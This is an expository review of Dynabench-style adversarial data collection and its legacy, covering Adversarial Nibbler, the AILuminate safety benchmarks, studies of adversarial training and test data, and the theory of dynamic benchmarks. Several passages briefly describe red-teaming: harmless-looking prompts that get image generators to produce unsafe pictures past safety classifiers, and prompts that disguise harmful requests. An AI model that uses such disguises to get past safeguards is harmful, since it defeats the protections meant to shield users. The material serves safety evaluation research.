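Adversarial Nibbler, the DataPerf challenge on image generators, asked people to find harmless-looking requests that lead to unsafe pictures, because companies already filtered openly harmful requests. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first round produced over 10,000 pairs of requests and images. People examined about 1,500 of these pairs in detail. Automatic safety classifiers had labelled as safe 14% of the images that people considered harmful.

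PRISM used the platform to collect people's preferences among model responses. Hannah Rose Kirk, who had led the *Hatemoji* project, and a large group of colleagues recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 live conversations between these participants and 21 language models. Participants chose the subjects and rated the responses, and the team linked the ratings to a survey of each person's background and views. Nobody had to fool a model, and no second person checked the ratings, because two people can reasonably prefer different answers.

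Adversarial Nibbler is also the clearest documented link between Dynabench and red-teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before others do. Its organisers called it a red-teaming method and ran it on the platform. It is harder to show that Dynabench influenced red-teaming more widely. AI companies' red-teamers also write inputs to test a live model and record its failures, but projects such as *Beat the Machine* had done this before Dynabench existed, so red-teaming could have developed in much the same way without it.

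### The same people, a different method

Several people from Dynabench went on to build safety benchmarks at MLCommons. Bertie Vidgen, who had led the hate speech task, was first author of *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Bartolo, Kirk and Adina Williams were co-authors. This trial version had 43,090 test prompts, which the team made by filling in templates.

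The full version, AILuminate, tests whether chatbots give harmful responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which Vidgen, Bartolo and Williams again co-wrote, describes how the benchmark's 24,000 English prompts were obtained. MLCommons hired three main suppliers, which wrote equal numbers of prompts for each category and for two kinds of imagined user. One asks for harmful help directly, and the other knows a few simple ways to disguise the request. Half of the prompts are a practice set for developers. The other half are secret, and MLCommons keeps further prompts in reserve.

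Unlike Dynabench's writers, the suppliers wrote to a specification, and their prompts did not have to defeat a target model to be included. Ghosh and colleagues state that neither imagined user represents an expert who keeps adjusting an attack in response to the model's answers, which is what Dynabench asked its writers to do. They left that kind of user for later versions. In a side project closer to Dynabench's method, the French company PRISM Eval (no relation to the PRISM dataset) was to create prompts optimised against the models under test, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*.

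AILuminate has since grown. By May 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* listed 59,624 prompts and 109 tested models across the family of benchmarks, which now includes tests of attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

MLCommons is also building a system that will use statistics to detect when a prompt no longer separates good models from bad ones, and then replace it with a reserve prompt (MLCommons, 2026). The method comes from item response theory, which the makers of school and medical exams use to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it distinguishes between candidates. Members of the public who qualify will be able to write prompts. AILuminate will then change over time, as Dynabench did, but the plan does not require contributors to write prompts against a current model. Secrecy and reserve prompts largely take the place of the repeated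 attacks used on Dynabench.

Kiela also moved away from the platform. After serving as head of research at Hugging Face, Kiela co-founded Contextual AI with Amanpreet Singh in 2023. The company builds AI systems that answer questions using a business's own documents. Vidgen had joined it by the time the AILuminate paper appeared. In May 2026 Kiela moved to Google DeepMind as a research scientist director, under a licensing deal that also brought over more than 20 of Contextual AI's researchers.

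## Whether adversarial collection gives better models and better benchmarks

Early projects such as ANLI had shown that models trained on adversarial examples do better on similar examples. It was still unclear whether the same workers could have helped more by writing ordinary examples, or whether a collection of one model's mistakes is a fair test of another model.

### One round of training data

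Some of Dynabench's own researchers ran the most careful comparison, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021). They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, a slightly better model, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same 10,000 passages, the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions per passage. Workers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

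The team then built training sets of equal size, with about 11,300 questions each for BERT. One set contained only questions that had fooled BERT, another was a random sample of everything the BERT group had written, and the third came from the group with no model. The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, then tested them on the *Beat the AI* questions and on 12 other question-answering datasets, which covered subjects such as news, trivia and biomedical research. The table shows the percentage of questions RoBERTa answered exactly right.

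| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a sample of all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI* questions that fooled RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (also written to fool a model) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

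Training on adversarially collected data improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them on other tests. BERT lost more than RoBERTa. BERT did significantly better with ordinary training data on nine of the 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on six of them.

The sample of all attempts was usually better training data than the successful attempts alone. One possible reason is that a question also counts as fooling the model when the answer attached to it is wrong, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Whatever the reason, this result is evidence against keeping only the successful attempts, as AdversarialQA did but ANLI did not.

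Workers also asked fewer questions of the kinds the model answered well. In the validation set of questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 in the ordinary set. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers asked for them less often.

In *Beat the AI*, mixing ordinary questions into the adversarial training data removed the harm. Kaushik and colleagues found the same when the test questions came from the same source as their ordinary data, but not always on other test sets. On NewsQA, for example, RoBERTa scored 33.9 after training on a mix that included the questions that had fooled BERT, and 44.2 when the added questions were ordinary.

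### Twenty rounds

Testing Dynabench's central idea, which was to keep updating the model that people attack, takes more than one round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected NLI data over 20 rounds. To make this feasible, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books, and two labels. One group of workers wrote hypotheses with no model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses a round, or 11,000 in total, and about 7,000 to 7,700 per group passed checks by other workers.

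Eight researchers wrote 1,000 test examples about the same ten paragraphs, without a model to fool. Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on examples written against an updated model reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which therefore scored about 79%. Training on examples written against an unchanging model gave a score between the two. The adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value for money.

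The hypotheses from the updated contest were longer, more varied and less predictive of the label. A classifier given only the hypothesis predicted the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data. The advantage also held for a newer model, ALBERT, though at 2.7 points it was roughly half as large as for RoBERTa.

The main weakness of this result is that the training and test examples were about the same ten paragraphs, with around 700 training examples for each. After twenty rounds, the RoBERTa models from all three groups performed about equally well on HANS and on an MNLI test set with unfamiliar kinds of text, and no better than the model they had started from.

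Neither study found that adversarial training data helps on ordinary text from new sources. One found harm after a single round, and the other found no difference after 20. Both used BERT-era models trained for one task, so the results may not carry over to the general-purpose models of 2026.

### Tests made of one model's mistakes

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who had led the creation of SNLI, and George Dahl of Google objected to testing models on adversarial data. They agreed that static benchmarks were failing and named Dynabench as a prominent response, but argued that a test should cover everything a task requires. A set of one model's mistakes leaves out whatever that model already does well, so a later model could lose those skills without scoring lower.

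Such a test can also reward a model for being different from the target model instead of better. Suppose the target gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a researcher uses those 100 as the test. Model A also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 10 are the same questions, so it scores 90%. Model B gets 50 wrong, all of them among the target's mistakes, so it scores 50% despite making half as many errors as Model A. Bowman and Dahl pointed out that a team could exploit this by avoiding any training text that the target had used, so that its model would make different mistakes.

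They wanted larger and better-checked static tests, which are expensive. Distinguishing a model that scores 98% from one that scores 98.1% takes about 100 times as many examples as distinguishing 80% from 81%. They estimated that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. This expense is a good reason to use hard examples, since a few thousand can be enough to separate the models.

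Bowman and Dahl also saw a place for contests in which people attack several systems and organisers compare how hard each is to fool. That comparison is close to the validated model error rate. The objection is strongest against the test sets that a round produces, which Dynabench's NLI leaderboard used.

Bowman then helped test the problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers mostly studied automatic filtering, because it let them try 18 different target models. Their program trained many simple classifiers on a target model's internal representation of each example, removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the rest.

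Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model and changed the rankings. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest target model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The scores were so close that a few examples could move a model several places. Models also tended to drop several places on tests filtered with the pretrained model they were based on. The filter kept more of the examples whose labels people disagreed about, so some of the added difficulty may have come from ambiguous examples.

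Phang and colleagues had only two human-written datasets, ANLI and AdversarialQA, and drew no strong conclusions from them. On the second and third ANLI rounds, most models not trained on ANLI scored at about chance. RoBERTa, the target in both rounds, scored well below chance. The sets were therefore hard for almost every model but unfairly hard for the target. Phang and colleagues advised researchers to test many models and not to judge a set's difficulty by its target's score.

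### The founders' replies and the cost

Kiela and colleagues had answered several of these worries in the 2021 Dynabench paper. They proposed attacking several models with different designs, as in the fourth NLI round. They admitted that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet, but assumed a group of good current models would be a reasonable stand-in for them. ANLI's copies of RoBERTa shared so many weaknesses that they give little support for this assumption, but models with different designs should share fewer.

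They also worried that annotators would concentrate on a model's latest weakness while the model forgot what it had learned earlier. They wanted researchers to keep testing on every old round, perhaps with less weight on older ones, and on good static benchmarks. They compared this to software testing, where developers keep old tests when they add new ones. Including static benchmarks also answers much of Bowman and Dahl's objection, because these cover skills that the target model already had. But it means that a dynamic benchmark still needs good static ones.

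To reduce the risk of unnatural data, the Dynabench paper recommended mixing in ordinary examples, preferably from real use, for both training and testing. This makes good sense for testing, but Kaushik's results suggest that it solves only part of the problem for training.

They considered comparability the main obstacle to getting researchers to adopt the method. They answered that machine translation researchers already used new test sets each year and didn't compare a score from 2016 with one from 2014. That is true, but accepting this practice means giving up on measuring progress across years with a single number. Rerunning old models on new rounds, as Dynaboard later made possible, was a better answer.

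An adversarially collected ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool, but argued that the extra expense "could turn out to be a bargain" if the benchmarks lasted longer.

### When more rounds stop helping

The Dynabench paper also suggested that annotators would eventually expose every bias in a model if old rounds were kept in use. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examined mathematically whether repeated rounds must keep improving models. In the main version, they made the generous assumptions that a perfect model exists, every label is correct, annotators find all of the current model's errors, and developers can always train a model whose error rate is at most ε on the data they receive. Each round adds the latest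 errors to the training mix, and the final answer is a majority vote of all the models so far.

If ε is 5% and the starting data represent the task well, the first model gets at most 5% of examples wrong. The second model trains on a mix of half ordinary data and half the first model's errors. Its error on the whole mix is at most 5%, so it gets at most 10% of the first model's errors wrong. Both models therefore fail together on at most 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, of all examples. A majority vote of three models is wrong only when at least two of them are. Adding a third model in the same way keeps the vote's error below a constant times ε², whereas a single model trained on static data is only guaranteed to keep its error within ε.

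Further progress is not guaranteed after three rounds. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds, there are tasks on which the vote's error can stay at ε²/8 or more, about 0.03% in this example. The cause is forgetting: if the mix has more than 20 equal parts, each is less than 5% of it, so a new model could get everything from one old round wrong and still meet its 5% target. Changing the sizes of the parts does not remove the limit.

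This proof covers the worst case, so the team also simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They gave more weight to examples the current model got wrong, instead of asking people for new ones. In both cases the error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible.

The "three rounds" result is not practical advice about when to stop, because the theory assumes unlimited data in every round. Wallace's team added only a few hundred examples at a time and saw the benefit of adversarial data only after the fourth round. The theory is more useful as a warning about bad labels. If people label more than a fraction ε of the examples at random, those examples come to make up a substantial part of the training mix, because no model can learn to get them right. ANLI's label checks reduced this danger, but there were more disputes to catch as the models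 improved.

Shirali and colleagues also found a design that does better. Organisers run three rounds and combine the three models by vote. They collect the combined model's errors, run three more rounds starting from the new mix, and then repeat this once. A vote of the three combined models, which takes nine rounds and nine models in total, reduces the error to a constant times ε³. The rounds have to run one after another because separate teams might find the same weaknesses. A third layer would take 27 rounds. The longest experiment that Shirali and colleagues knew of, Wallace's, had 20.

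### Whether the benchmarks lasted

ANLI stayed hard for longer than GLUE. In 2020, GPT-3 barely beat guessing on ANLI when given only a few examples of the task. In late 2021, when the first ANLI rounds were about two years old, only the largest DeBERTa models in Phang's experiment clearly beat guessing on the second and third rounds. But those models had not trained on ANLI, so their results show that the task was hard to transfer to and don't show that it was impossible to learn.

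A much larger study of how benchmarks age appeared in 2026. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and measured whether each one could still separate the five best models on its leaderboard:

saturation index = exp(−(gap ÷ uncertainty)²)

The gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores, and the uncertainty is an estimate of how much that difference could vary by chance. An index near 1 means the top models can no longer be told apart by their scores on the benchmark. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the team called high or very high saturation.

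That count depends heavily on how the team calculated uncertainty. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of examples. For example, on a test with 3,200 examples, the size of ANLI's, where the best model scores 90% and the fifth 85%, the index is 0.52, or moderate saturation. With the actual number of examples, it would be practically zero. When the team recalculated the index using actual test sizes, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

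Age and test-set size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes uncertainty, which falls as test size grows. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

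Akhtar and colleagues praise Dynabench as an example of how to resist saturation, because new data keep changing what developers have to optimise for. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test it statistically, since they recorded each benchmark's properties once and did not track refreshed test sets. In the same passage they praise BIG-Bench, a very broad collection of tasks, which they had left out of their 60 benchmarks because its leaderboard data were inadequate.

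*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends regular updates for benchmarks in general. In slides for a June 2026 talk on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warned that governments often cannot update official lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks go out of date.

Dynabench's datasets get this protection only while people keep adding rounds. A finished round is a static benchmark, so ANLI's three test sets can become outdated too. When the 2021 paper appeared, none of the tasks Dynabench launched with had gone beyond four rounds. Question answering was in its second round, which had added only about 400 examples to the 36,000 from *Beat the AI*.
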